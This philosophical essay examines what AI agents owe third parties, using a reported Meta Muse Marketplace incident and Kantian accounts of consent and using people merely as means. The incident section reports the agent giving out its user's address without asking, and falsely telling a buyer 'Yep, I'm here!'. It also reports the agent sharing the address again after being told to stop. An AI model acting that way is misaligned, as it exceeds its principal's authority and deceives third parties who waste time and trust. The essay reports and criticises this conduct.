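# Third Parties Used by AI Agents Acting for Someone Else: Consent, Instruction and Permission

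## What happens to other people when an AI agent acts for someone?

An AI agent is software built on a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that carries out tasks for someone by sending messages, making calls or buying things. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but an agent runs the same kind of model in a loop, as Sataua explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026), so it can keep taking steps while its user does something else. Meta launched an agent for the general public, Muse, in September 2026, and by mid-October OpenAI had a line of always-on agents called dots.

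The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and whose instructions it follows, is its principal. The developer is the company that builds the agent and decides what it does by default and when it stops to ask. Developers have interests of their own. Muse carries no advertising, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), but Meta sells subscriptions to heavy users and is looking into commerce as a further source of revenue. Anyone else whom the agent deals with or affects is a third party. (Philosophers also say "agent" for whoever's conduct they are judging. With software of that name about, "actor" is the safer word.)

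Agents commonly take up third parties' attention by contacting them, bargain with them over money, schedule their time, and get information from them, sometimes about other people. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises an agent that sends emails, negotiates, gets a better price for a car, lowers a bill, and remembers friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. The better price for the car comes at the expense of the other party to the sale.

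The safeguards that Meta describes on the same page all protect the user, and none involves consulting the person who will receive an email. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. A second program, the Sentinel, has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, and it also asks the user when it needs permission. The user can read a full log of what Muse has done and plans to do.

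Third parties also differ in how much they know about what the agent is doing. A counterparty, someone the agent bargains or makes an arrangement with, at least knows that some kind of deal is under way. A person the agent asks for information knows the question, but perhaps not what the answer is for. The person the information is about may know nothing. For example, if Muse remembers a friend's allergy, it probably learned about it from the host rather than the friend.

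### One evening in Toronto

On 26 September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day as an experiment. He was selling a small used keyboard, a Logitech MX Keys Mini, for CA$15. According to Markus Brinsa's reconstruction of the evening on the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, Robb entered pickup times, payment options and his address as the pickup location, and told Muse to keep its conversations with buyers "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, the options were "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". Robb chose "Allow Always", which he took to mean that Muse could answer messages without asking him each time. He expected it to check with him before accepting an offer.

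A man named Usman offered $10, and Muse accepted. The arrangements for the visit are described in a Chinese-language retelling of screenshots that Robb later posted, 华尔街见闻's *“让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！”曝Meta Muse「替人办事」翻车*. The seller's account told Usman that he would have to collect the keyboard. Usman said he would try to come that evening and would message first, and they agreed on a time between 8 and 10 pm. Muse gave him the address.

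Usman reached the building at about 9:15 with his wife and daughter. He wrote that he had arrived and sent a photograph of the door. At 9:27 the seller's account replied, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was not at home and said he did not know anyone was coming. Nobody came down, and Usman kept writing, asked why the seller had wasted his time, and left at 9:38. He gave Robb a negative rating.

At 10:27 an apology went out from Robb's account, saying that something had come up that evening and offering another day. Usman replied that he had driven half an hour to find nobody there, and that if the seller still wanted a sale, the seller could bring him the keyboard. It is unclear who wrote the apology. 华尔街见闻 attributes it to Robb, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reports a screenshot in which Muse tells Robb that it had sent an apology.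 If Muse wrote it, the excuse was a second invention, and Usman was still corresponding with software while he believed he was arguing with the seller.

Robb told Muse never again to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and asked why it had given out his address. Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that the agent said it had treated the combination of the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to include the address in them. It added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." Robb says he then explicitly told it to stop sharing the address, tested the instruction with friends, and saw Muse share it again.

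In Meta's first public response, David Singleton of the Muse team said that when the company had looked into similar reports before, it had consistently found Muse following direct instructions and asking properly for permission. Robb disputes that this happened in his case and says Muse asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there, though he concedes that the permission settings were partly to blame. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) fairly points out that Singleton was talking about earlier cases, but also that Robb's screenshots do not prove that Muse overstepped. The permission in dispute is close to what lawyers call actual authority, the power to act for a principal that an agent reasonably understands the principal to have given. Sataua reports that Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, and that Meta went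 over with Robb what had gone wrong.

### What the buyer knew

The press mostly covered this as a story about the seller's privacy. The summary of TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* lists the published address, the low offer and the absent seller. Sood worries about a stranger turning up at someone's home. Veronica Rivera, a Georgia Tech security researcher whom Sataua interviewed, compares using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list" and says the risk depends on which keys. These worries are reasonable, but the stranger in this case was Usman, who came with his family because the seller's account had invited him.

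The best evidence of what Usman knew is his own half of the chat. Chatbots Behaving Badly covers the evening from his side more fully than the news reports do. In it, Brinsa argues that nothing would have led Usman to suspect a machine, since every message came under Robb's name and was written as "I". This is Brinsa's inference, not Usman's testimony, but the chat supports it. Usman asked why the seller was wasting his time if he didn't want to sell, which suggests he thought there was a seller upstairs, ignoring him. Robb chose which screenshots to post, and a chat log can't show a suspicion that Usman kept to himself. Still, as far as anyone can tell from the chat, Usman wrongly believed that a man had accepted his $10, was expecting him and was at home.

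It cost him a half-hour drive (presumably another one back) and twenty-three minutes outside a door, eleven of them after "Yep, I'm here!"

Whether Robb gave permission has little bearing on what happened to Usman. If Robb had approved the price, address, time and automatic replies in advance, he would have no complaint, but Usman would have the same one, because "Yep, I'm here!" would still be false. If Robb had approved nothing but happened to be in when Usman arrived, he would still have a grievance about his address, but Usman would quite possibly have been able to buy the keyboard.

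Robb had asked for messages that sounded human. That was a request about tone, and nobody reports that he asked Muse to pass for him or to make up where he was. But a buyer who reads short, casual, human-sounding messages from a man's account will assume he wrote them. Robb's request, the developer's design, and whatever produced the 9:27 reply may each have helped mislead Usman.

Usman also had no practical way to object, because that would have required first finding out that there was an agent. But at least one large company has managed to refuse the agent's business, since Constantin notes that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

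### Dana, Omar and Lee

The Toronto case is a messy test of principle because the agent may have malfunctioned, the two sides disagree about what it was allowed to do, and the principal suffered along with the buyer. It is harder to say what is wrong, if anything is, when an agent does exactly what it was told and its principal is delighted. An invented case makes that question easier to examine.

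Omar is selling a used bicycle for £300 but would accept £200. Dana would pay up to £280. Neither knows the other's limit. Dana tells her AI agent to buy the bicycle as cheaply as it can and to ask Omar's flatmate, Lee, whether Omar needs money.

At any price *P* between £200 and £280, Omar and Dana both do better than they would with no sale. Omar gains *P* − 200 and Dana gains 280 − *P*, so bargaining within that range only divides a fixed total of £80. At £240 they gain £40 each. Suppose Lee confirms that Omar is short of cash, and the agent therefore holds out until Omar comes down to £210. Dana now gains £70 and Omar £10. Lee's answer has moved £30 from Omar to Dana, while Lee gains nothing and may face an awkward conversation at home.

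Dana is the principal, Omar is the counterparty, and Lee is the person asked for information. Omar is also the person the information is about. He can turn down any price the agent offers, but he has no chance to refuse the question to Lee, because nobody asks him about it. Lee can decline to answer, but may take the question for friendly concern. Dana's instruction does not cover whether the agent should mention that it is software or that it is asking on behalf of a buyer, and "as cheaply as it can" gives the agent some reason to mention neither.

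### Using people

If Omar found out about the question to Lee, he might well say that Dana had used him. The best-known rule against using people is the Formula of Humanity, from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). It requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*.

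The formula forbids using a person *merely* as a means, though people often remember it as a ban on using others at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get food, and nobody is worse off. Similarly, Dana could not buy a bicycle from Omar without using him, and he uses her to get money for it. Philosophers disagree about what counts as using someone merely as a means, but one leading view is that it depends on whether the other person can consent.

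The encyclopedia sets out one account of plain "using", on which an actor uses another person if she intentionally does something to or with that person to achieve an end of hers, and intends that person's presence or participation to contribute to it. A runner who enjoys a passer-by's singing does not use the singer, because she does nothing to or with him. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony does something to the spectator, but she does not use him either, because she does not intend his presence to help her. A tourist who asks for directions does use the person he asks, since he relies on what that person knows, but there is normally nothing wrong with that.

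By that definition, the question to Lee is a use of Lee, much as the tourist's question is a use of the passer-by. The haggling is a use of Omar, since the purchase needs him to take part. It is less clear whether the question to Lee also uses Omar, who isn't there and contributes nothing himself, though facts about him are used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using information derived from a person counts as using that person, and notes that if it does, the constraint would apply to the practices of technology companies. The constraint would then also cover Omar in his second role, as the subject of the question to Lee, where he has the least chance to object.

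Kant's rule is absolute, so benefits to others cannot justify breaking it. A surgeon may not take the organs of one unwilling person to save five others, and if that is so, saving Dana £30 does not justify an exception either. To make the agent's conduct towards Omar or Lee permissible, Dana's instruction would have to change the nature of that conduct rather than outweigh the wrong, and it is not obvious how words between Dana and her software could do that. The rule also does not cover every wrong, since an actor can avoid using anyone merely as a means and still act wrongly. Kant's example is contempt, which one can show to a person without using him for anything. So even if the agent's treatment of Lee passes this test, it might be objectionable on some other ground.

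Two questions remain. The first is whose consent matters when an agent contacts, bargains with, schedules or questions somebody. When Muse wrote "I never asked you for consent", "you" meant Robb, and nobody seems to have thought of asking Usman. The second is whether Dana's instruction to her agent can make it permissible to treat Omar or Lee in a way that they have not agreed to.

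## When is a person used merely as a means?

In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay it, although he knows he never will. Kant says this borrower wants to use the lender merely as a means, "without the other at the same time containing in himself ...", in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The lender does not contain the end, he argues, because the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him".

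Most modern accounts of using people merely as means start from a few of those words. "Cannot possibly agree" may mean that the lender has no chance to refuse what the borrower is really doing. But in his first sentence Kant describes a lender who simply has not agreed, which suggests that the problem is the lack of agreement, whatever its cause. People also say "I can't possibly agree to that" about a terrible proposal they fully understand, meaning that they have overwhelming reasons to refuse. Finally, "containing the end" sounds like a requirement about shared aims, with consent secondary.

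All of these readings condemn the lying borrower, which is no surprise, since he is the case they start from. They come apart elsewhere.

The sale of Omar's bicycle can supply a close relative of the false promise. Suppose that honest haggling would have ended at £240. Instead, Dana's agent tells Omar that another seller has offered her a similar bicycle for £210. There is no other seller. Omar would rather take £210 than lose the sale, so he matches the price. He is £10 better off than with no sale and £30 worse off than he would have been without the lie, and Dana has the £30. (Whether software can itself use anybody is a separate question. To test the definitions, one can imagine Dana typing the message herself.)

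### Possible consent

Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard hold that an actor uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot consent to the use. Consent here requires a real chance to refuse. Korsgaard's conditions for it are "knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings" (quoted in Parfit, 2002, *What We Could Rationally Will*). People cannot consent if they are deceived, because they lack that knowledge, or if they are coerced, because they lack that power.

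The account works best for ordinary swindles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a repairer tricks a customer into authorising expensive work on his refrigerator. The customer agrees to the repair, but he has no chance to refuse the lie about the refrigerator. He could refuse it only if he saw through it, and then it would no longer deceive him. Omar likewise has no chance to refuse the lie he is told, even though he is free to turn down £210.

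The standard counterexample is a jogger who has collapsed, unconscious, in a park. She can neither accept nor refuse cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), so it seems to follow that a passer-by who revives her uses her merely as a means and acts wrongly, which hardly anyone believes. One possible repair is to count only cases in which the actor has made the other person unable to consent, which the passer-by did not do. But the encyclopedia points out that this repair would excuse a man who sexually assaults someone whom a stranger has drugged.

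A better repair uses the distinction in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* between tests of the actor's plan and tests of the other person's condition. The paper discusses a taxi driver hypnotised into believing that he cannot refuse a fare. He really cannot refuse, but a passenger who knows nothing about the hypnosis does him no wrong. O'Neill and Korsgaard assess the passenger's plan, which doesn't depend on the driver being unable to refuse. The same distinction seems to help with the jogger. A plan to revive people who have collapsed doesn't depend on their having no say, whereas the assailant's plan does.

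Surprise parties are harder, because the plan does depend on somebody's ignorance. You lie to your sister-in-law about where you will be on Saturday because she would let the secret out to your spouse. She has no chance to refuse the lie. In a more serious example from Parfit, you ask me whether Grey is a murderer. I lie because you would be unable to hide that you knew the truth, and Grey would kill you too. Parfit thinks you would have a fair complaint against me if I didn't lie. Asking for your consent would spoil the deception, but he calls this a "merely technical problem". If people could delete chosen memories, you could agree to the lie and then forget agreeing.

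Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, explains that O'Neill and Korsgaard answer cases like these differently. O'Neill applies her test only to an actor's fundamental maxim, the basic principle the person is acting on. The party host's principle is presumably something about pleasing a spouse, and the lie to the sister-in-law is a detail. Kahn admits that this answer may strike people as sophistical, since one starts to wonder when a deception really counts as a deception. Korsgaard accepts that the Formula of Humanity forbids all deception, but she treats it as a standard for dealings among people of good will. For dealings with murderers she turns to another of Kant's formulas, the Formula of Universal Law, which asks whether everyone could act on the same maxim, and she argues that it permits the lie.

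Dana would have trouble using O'Neill's answer to say that her principle was to buy a bicycle cheaply and that the imaginary seller was a detail. The message to Omar fits O'Neill's own description, quoted by Kahn, of how deception normally works. The deceiver displays an intention that points to an acceptable principle and hides the principle actually at work. Omar sees a buyer comparing two bicycles. The actual policy is to get prices down with invented competition, which works only as long as he doesn't see it. Dana has every reason to make sure Omar never learns of it, whereas the sister-in-law will learn everything on Saturday night and will probably be pleased.

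The opposite objection is that possible consent rules out too little. The example in Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020) is again the surgeon who takes one person's organs to save five others. An extreme altruist could consent to that, so nothing in the nature of the act makes consent impossible. If the test is only whether people *can* consent, the surgeon passes even when the victim refuses. Korsgaard could reply that cutting up an unwilling person is a different act from operating on a volunteer, and that nobody can consent to being overpowered. That seems right, but the verdict then depends on which description of the act one picks, and the victim's actual refusal determines that choice.

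### Actual consent

Kleingeld makes actual consent the centre of the account. On her definition, an actor uses another person merely as a means if and only if:

1. the actor uses that person as a means to the actor's own ends;
2. the actor does not, on moral principle, make the use depend on that person's consent;
3. where "consent" means that the person really and genuinely agrees to serve the actor's end in that particular way.

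She first points to the order of Kant's two sentences. Kant says that the lender does not contain the borrower's end, then explains that he could not. On her reading, what matters is that the lender does not consent, and the impossibility explains why he doesn't. She also cites lectures Kant gave while writing the *Groundwork*, where he is recorded as saying that a servant under contract "must also will it".

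Kleingeld's second condition, the unusual one, is that the actor would have stopped if the person had refused, and would have done so on principle. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who selects prisoners for dangerous medical experiments. One of them is a convinced utilitarian who is genuinely willing to suffer for the benefit of future patients. The dictator laughs at him and carries on. If consent alone were enough, she would be using every prisoner merely as a means except this one, which is odd, because she treats them all alike and would have used him anyway. A dictator who picked only volunteers because it amused her would still fail the second condition.

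The third condition applies to Omar's case. Omar agreed to £210, but he thought he was matching a competitor's price. Consent obtained by deceit is not genuine, and a person has to know which end he is serving and how. *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (Kleingeld 2024), a reply to critics, lists deceiving among the acts that one can perform only by using somebody merely as a means. Such acts are strictly forbidden, whatever the actor's further purpose. This clearly rules out the £210 message, but it also counts against the surprise party, unless one can presume that the sister-in-law would agree.

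The unconscious jogger gives no actual consent either. Kleingeld's original answer was that the rescuer does not use her at all. The rescuer's end is to save her life and his means is CPR, so the jogger is the person he helps rather than his means of helping. He would be using her if he roamed the parks looking for people to revive so that he could become famous.

This answer depends on what counts as using. On the account of "using" given earlier, a doctor uses every patient she treats, and philosophers disagree about whether that is absurd. In the 2024 reply, Kleingeld adds a second defence that does not depend on this dispute. Rescuers may presume that people who collapse in parks want to live, unless something such as a living will shows otherwise. This presumption covers the CPR, but it would not cover posting photographs of the unconscious woman with the rescuer's hands on her chest.

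Kleingeld also uses it to address a harder case, in which a doctor can save an unconscious patient only with an experimental treatment and therefore enrols the patient in a study. She argues that the doctor may presume consent to the treatment but not to the study. Researchers ordinarily ask for consent to the study as soon as they can and remove the data if the patient refuses.

An example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen is harder for Kleingeld to explain. Someone with a light shining in her eyes moves so that another person's body blocks it. She uses his body solely for her own benefit and without asking him, yet hardly anyone thinks she has done wrong. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent must always be explicit, so perhaps people who stand in public places tacitly consent to being used as shade. But even if he said he minded, it is hard to believe that she would have to move back into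 the light.

Kahn discusses a similar case from Japa Pallikkathayil, in which someone looks out of a window to see whether passers-by are wearing coats and one of them signals to her to stop. He suggests that respecting the signal may be less absurd than it sounds. People have a right to look at a disfigured stranger in a coffee shop, but respect may still require them to look away. This is a good point about staring, because attention itself can hurt. But the man casting the shade loses nothing, and a rule that lets him forbid its use seems to protect something other than his standing as a person.

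### Rational consent

Parfit thinks a right to choose how others treat us is unworkable once an act affects several people. In a case he calls Earthquake, you and a stranger named Black are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. They cannot let both of you choose. If they needed your permission and you refused, they would have to leave Black to die.

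Parfit reads Kant's "cannot possibly agree" as a claim about reasons. Under his Rational Consent Principle, it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. A person could rationally consent if the relevant facts give him sufficient reason to, and these reasons can come from other people's interests as well as his own. You would have sufficient reason either to keep your leg or to give it up to save Black's life. Black, if she is young and can expect a good life, would not have sufficient reason to die so that you could keep your leg. Saving Black is therefore the only act to which you could both rationally consent, and this seems the right answer.

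The same reasoning has a less comfortable result in a case called Bridge. White is standing on a trapdoor above a railway line, and the only way to stop a runaway train from killing five people is to drop her in front of it. Parfit argues that White could rationally sacrifice herself for the five, and so could rationally consent to being dropped. The principle then permits dropping her even if she would refuse. Parfit accepts this result, but says that killing White may still be wrong for a reason other than this principle.

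Kleingeld objects that Kant never allows killing, theft or false promises on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed. The larger worry is that the actor can consider the other person's reasons carefully and still end up deciding for them, without listening to what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the surgeon who takes organs might be treating her victim only in ways to which he could rationally consent, even while he begs for his life.

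In her 2024 paper, Kleingeld makes a similar point about rich misers. If misers have a duty to help the poor, they could rationally consent to a theft that helps the poor, and the thief may ignore their protests. People who already give their money to good causes could not rationally consent to a theft that merely enriches the thief. On this view, whether a theft is wrong depends on the thief's purpose and the owner's character.

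Parfit limits the danger. A rapist cannot excuse himself by claiming that his victim could rationally have consented, because it often matters whether people do consent at the time. Parfit therefore revises the test to ask whether someone could rationally have agreed *in advance and irrevocably*, knowing that she might later object. Before anaesthetics, patients could rationally agree to surgery on those terms, but people could almost never rationally agree to sex on them. He also concedes that the principle may be too paternalistic where an act affects only one person.

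Omar probably could not have agreed in advance to let buyers lie to him about rival offers, because the lie only moves £30 from him to Dana, which is worse for him and no better overall. Even a seller who would gladly give a buyer £30 might have no reason to agree to be tricked out of it. But this verdict depends on who needs the money and how much, and Dana makes that estimate while standing to gain £30. A poor buyer facing a rich seller could convince herself that the seller would have had reason to agree.

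### Sharing an end

Consent plays little or no part in several accounts based on Kant's phrase about containing the end. On these accounts, an actor uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot share the actor's end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses of "cannot".

It might be logically impossible for the person being used to share the user's aim. A lender who shares a borrower's aim of never repaying the money is giving it away rather than lending it. This test counts a false promise to repay as using the lender merely as a means, but it may not count a mugging, since the victim could happen to have been hoping to give the mugger $100 and failed to recognise him.

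On Korsgaard's alternative account, an actor uses someone merely as a means by preventing them from choosing whether to contribute to the actor's end. This covers the mugger and Dana, whose invented seller hides from Omar what he is contributing to. But it also covers lost young men who, too embarrassed to ask for help, secretly follow an experienced hiker down to the car park, giving him no choice about guiding them. One proposed amendment is that the person must have a *right* to that choice, but applying it to the hiker requires a theory of rights.

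The remaining possibility is that sharing the end would be irrational. Kant holds that someone who wills an end must also will the necessary means or give up the end. A patient who intends to attend his daughter's wedding cannot rationally will that a surgeon remove his heart beforehand. If he would not give up the wedding even if he knew his organs could help others, he cannot share the surgeon's end.

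This version handles theft, fraud and murder well, but it fails with fair competition. *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), by Samuel Kerstein, gives the example of a tennis tournament in which you and your opponent each try to win first place by defeating the other. Neither of you can share the other's end without giving up your own. On this version, then, each of you uses the other merely as a means and acts wrongly, even if nobody breaks a rule.

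Haggling has the same structure as the tennis match. If Dana's end is to get the lowest price and Omar's is to get the highest, he cannot share hers. The account condemns the false offer of £210, but for a reason that also condemns a polite and truthful "would you take £210?" One way out is to describe Dana's end more narrowly, as owning the bicycle at a price Omar will accept. He can share that end, but not the end of getting the bicycle from him by inventing a competitor. The verdict then depends on which description of her end we choose.

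A more natural answer is that tennis players freely enter the tournament, knowing that others will try to beat them, and that people who put things up for sale expect buyers to want them for less. This seems correct, but it is an appeal to consent, so an account of shared ends cannot explain bargaining without relying on the rival accounts. It also leaves open which tactics people accept when they agree to bargain. Lying about rival offers may well differ in this respect from refusing to name one's limit.

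### Duties before consent

In the counterexamples to consent, it seems to matter a great deal whether someone consents to our taking his money or kidney, but not at all whether he consents to our using his shade. Melissa Seymour Fahmy explains this pattern by arguing that consent matters only where a duty makes it matter.

Some duties are *consent-sensitive*, which means that the person to whom we owe them can release us by consenting. Omar, for example, can lend or sell Dana his bicycle and so release her from the duty not to ride off on it. Other duties hold even if the person consents. On Fahmy's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those that rely on moral concepts, X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X is using Y and the use violates a duty that X owes to Y, whether or not Y's consent could have released X from that duty.

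This account easily handles the cases that are problems for the others. The passer-by breaks no duty to the jogger, the dazzled woman breaks no duty to the man in the light, and the tennis player breaks no duty to his opponent so long as he plays fair. The account can also explain how someone might use a consenting person merely as a means. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave. She understands the terms and accepts. If he has a duty not to treat anyone as a slave, and she has no power to waive it, he uses her merely as a means even though she consents.

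Kant probably thought that consent could fail in this way. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* points out that he condemned servility, which servile people presumably go along with, and that he held that unmarried people who have sex use each other merely as means, even if both are willing. The paper allows that he may be mistaken about sex, but one can still conclude from his views that consent was not his whole criterion. Kleingeld's account can partly accommodate this, because she holds that people ought not to consent to some uses, such as slavery, and that nobody should ask them to.

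The same paper argues that Kant's famous sentence is not about consent. Translators give the German verb *einstimmen* as "agree", and the paper collects twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives. In most of them "consent" makes poor sense, as when he writes of nature's being in *Einstimmung* with freedom. "Align" or "attune" would be closer. This weakens the readings that rely on the sentence, but it has little effect on Kleingeld's remark about the servant, where Kant uses a different and much plainer verb.

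The usual objection to Fahmy's account is that it presupposes the duties it was meant to explain. People hoped to learn from the ban on using others merely as means what they may not do to one another, but they can't if they must already know their duties to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the milder objection that such an account can be no clearer than the moral notions in it. Fahmy and others derive duties from the dignity of persons, so the account isn't empty, but people also disagree about what dignity requires.

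A defender can reply that coercion works the same way. Nobody can tell whether a threat wrongs someone without knowing what the two people owe each other, but "coercion" is still a useful word. I think this shows the account may be *true*.

The account is little help to anyone unsure what the duties are. Most people would say that Dana owes Omar the truth about whether another seller exists, and if she does, her lie uses him merely as a means. Someone who thinks bluffing is part of haggling will deny that she has this duty, and the account offers no way to settle the disagreement.

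### The gangster who buys coffee

Parfit doubts that using someone merely as a means always involves acting wrongly. He imagines a gangster who regards other people as tools and would injure them whenever it benefited him. When this man buys a cup of coffee, he treats the seller just as he would treat a vending machine. He would steal from her if it were worth the trouble, as he would smash the machine, but it isn't, so he pays. Parfit concludes that the gangster treats her merely as a means and that his attitude is wrong, but that he does nothing wrong in paying for his coffee.

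Parfit takes "merely" literally. On his view, we do not treat someone merely as a means if a significant moral belief, or real concern for that person, limits what we would do to them. When his mother was travelling on a Chinese river in the 1930s, bandits stopped her boat. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, and they let her choose which of two rings to keep. They may have acted wrongly, but they did not treat her merely as a means.

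Parfit considers a compromise, on which it is wrong to *harm* people without their consent in a way that treats them merely as means. This does not condemn the gangster for buying coffee. But suppose he can save his own child's life only by bruising a stranger's leg. He would be harming the stranger without consent while regarding him merely as a means, yet most people would still let him do it. Parfit therefore concludes that it is wrong to regard people merely as means, but that whether a harmful act is wrong depends on whether it is the only way to achieve some good aim and whether the harm is out of proportion to that aim.

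However, this view no longer fits Kant's own example. A borrower who makes a false promise might still refuse to bankrupt the lender or murder his family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the borrower would then have some moral concern for the lender, and so would not literally be treating him merely as a means, though Kant says he is. Likewise, if Dana would lie to Omar about a price but would never steal his bicycle, she is not treating him merely as a means. Her lie can still be wrong, but for a different reason.

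Kleingeld can accept the verdict on the coffee without accepting this use of the phrase. Kant's shopkeeper charges children the normal price only because honesty is good for business. He does what duty requires, but not on the principle it requires. Kleingeld says the same of the rescuer who revives joggers to become famous. He uses the jogger merely as a means, which is wrong, but reviving her is still permissible. On either view, a person can act decently in a transaction even if they would have behaved badly if that had benefited them.

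### The £210 offer, false and true

Suppose Dana's agent sends Omar the same message, but the offer it describes is real instead of false. Another seller has offered Dana a similar bicycle for £210, and Omar matches the price.

| Account | If the offer is false, does Dana use Omar merely as a means? | If the offer is true? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible consent | Yes. He cannot refuse a lie he does not know about. | No. He knows what is going on and can say no. |
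| Actual consent | Yes. Deceit makes his agreement spurious. | No, provided Dana would, on principle, have done without the bicycle if he had refused. |
| Rational consent | Probably. He has no sufficient reason to accept being tricked out of £30. | No. He has good reason to take £210 when his minimum is £200. |
| Sharing an end | Yes. | Also yes, if her end is the lowest possible price. |
| Breach of duty | Yes, if she owes him the truth about rival offers. | No, since she breaks no duty. |
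| Attitude alone | Only if no moral concern limits what she would do to him. | The same. |

On the consent accounts and the duty account, Dana's lie uses Omar merely as a means because it closely resembles Kant's false promise, in that she gets something from him by making him believe what she knows is untrue. The shared-ends account gives the same verdict, but partly for a reason unrelated to lying, since if Dana's end is described broadly, honest haggling would also count as using Omar merely as a means. Only the attitude test gives no clear verdict, because it depends on Dana's general outlook, which one lie is not enough to establish.

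Omar receives £210 whether or not the other seller exists. If the true offer is fair and the false one is not, the objection to the lie can't simply be that he ends up with less money.

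## Whose consent is needed to contact, bargain with, schedule or question someone?

Omar has a claim to his bicycle, and some claim to his peace and quiet, his evenings and the privacy of his bank balance. By putting the bicycle up for sale, he lets strangers bother him about it, but they may not take it or open his post. If Fahmy is right that consent matters only where it can release someone from a duty, asking just whether Omar has consented to Dana's AI agent makes little sense, because he may have agreed to hear from it without agreeing that it could question Lee.

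The *scope* of a person's consent is philosophers' term for the range of actions it permits. Tom Dougherty has written much of the recent work on it. Most of the debate concerns sex and medicine, where acting outside someone's consent is a serious wrong. The stakes are far lower in the sale of a second-hand bicycle, but many of the arguments still apply.

### Contact

Nobody can ask a person for consent before contacting them, because asking is already contact. A tourist who wants directions has to interrupt a stranger to find out whether the stranger minds. If people are to approach one another at all, they need a standing permission, which they give tacitly by going along with the custom. This permission only lets you approach at a reasonable hour and say what you want, and you should go away if the answer is no.

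Omar's advert goes further, since it invites messages about the bicycle, but it doesn't mention software. Dougherty (2021) argues in *The Scope of Consent* that in such cases the scope of consent depends on the evidence about how to interpret it. Ichikawa (2022) states the principle in full in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. Consent that someone has given and not withdrawn covers an act if both the available evidence and any further evidence the other party has a duty to collect sufficiently support the reading that the person meant to permit that act.

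Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a friend who has permission to stay in a summer house and wonders about bringing a dog. The friend should consider the conventions for house guests, past conversations and what the owner is like. None of these automatically settles the matter, and the friend may have to ask.

By that standard, Omar's advert probably covers one message from Dana's agent, which takes him no longer to read than one from Dana. The problem is the number of messages he would get if every buyer used an agent. Suppose 200 people want a bicycle and 40 people are selling one. If each buyer writes to three sellers, each seller gets 15 messages on average. If each buyer's agent writes to every seller, each seller gets 200, although at most 40 buyers can get a bicycle. At a minute per reply, Omar would spend three hours and twenty minutes replying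 instead of 15 minutes.

Each of those messages looks like the ones Omar invited. He didn't invite all of them together, but no single buyer sends them all. The convention was tolerable because calling was a nuisance for the caller too, so people could publish a phone number and hear mostly from serious callers. Now that contact takes the sender no effort, a custom that grew up under the old conditions is weak evidence that anyone welcomes it.

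Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, warn against unthinkingly extending norms made for one technology to another. They are defending AI agents, which many websites block as though they were malicious bots. But the warning applies equally to norms made for humans, so people's willingness to deal with human strangers doesn't automatically extend to agents.

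They also propose that someone who is entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, since the agent claims no entitlement of its own. If this held for people as well as websites, Dana's permission to write to Omar would extend to her agent. However, the permission may depend on how she uses it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, distinguish whether a user may do something in an online account from whether she may have software do it for her. They note that some of the costs of automation fall on counterparties rather than on the company supplying the agent, so the right they defend does not protect automation that ignores limits on how often it may act.

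Something similar seems right for Omar. Dana's agent may write to him once, as she could, and perhaps follow up once. It should not write to forty sellers, because the custom that allows such messages assumed she would pick three. Omar can also withdraw the permission by telling the agent to stop, but this protects him less than it used to, because if 200 senders write to him, he has to refuse each one separately after its first message.

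### Bargaining

When Omar advertises, he agrees to bargain over the price, even if he doesn't approve of everything buyers do. Dougherty observes in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that people who play contact sports typically take on the risk of concussion by understanding that the sport can cause it and playing anyway. Sellers likewise know that buyers will make low first offers, keep their limits to themselves and threaten to walk away.

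Dougherty's earlier view makes it hard to explain why this is enough. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty (2013) held that people validly consent to an event only if they would still be happy to go along with it after learning any of its features. A feature that would make someone refuse is a *deal-breaker*. Suppose that Omar and Dana settle at £250. Omar would have refused that price if he had known that Dana would pay £280, and Dana would have refused it if she had known that he would take £200. So on this view neither validly consents to the sale, and the same is true of nearly every bargain.

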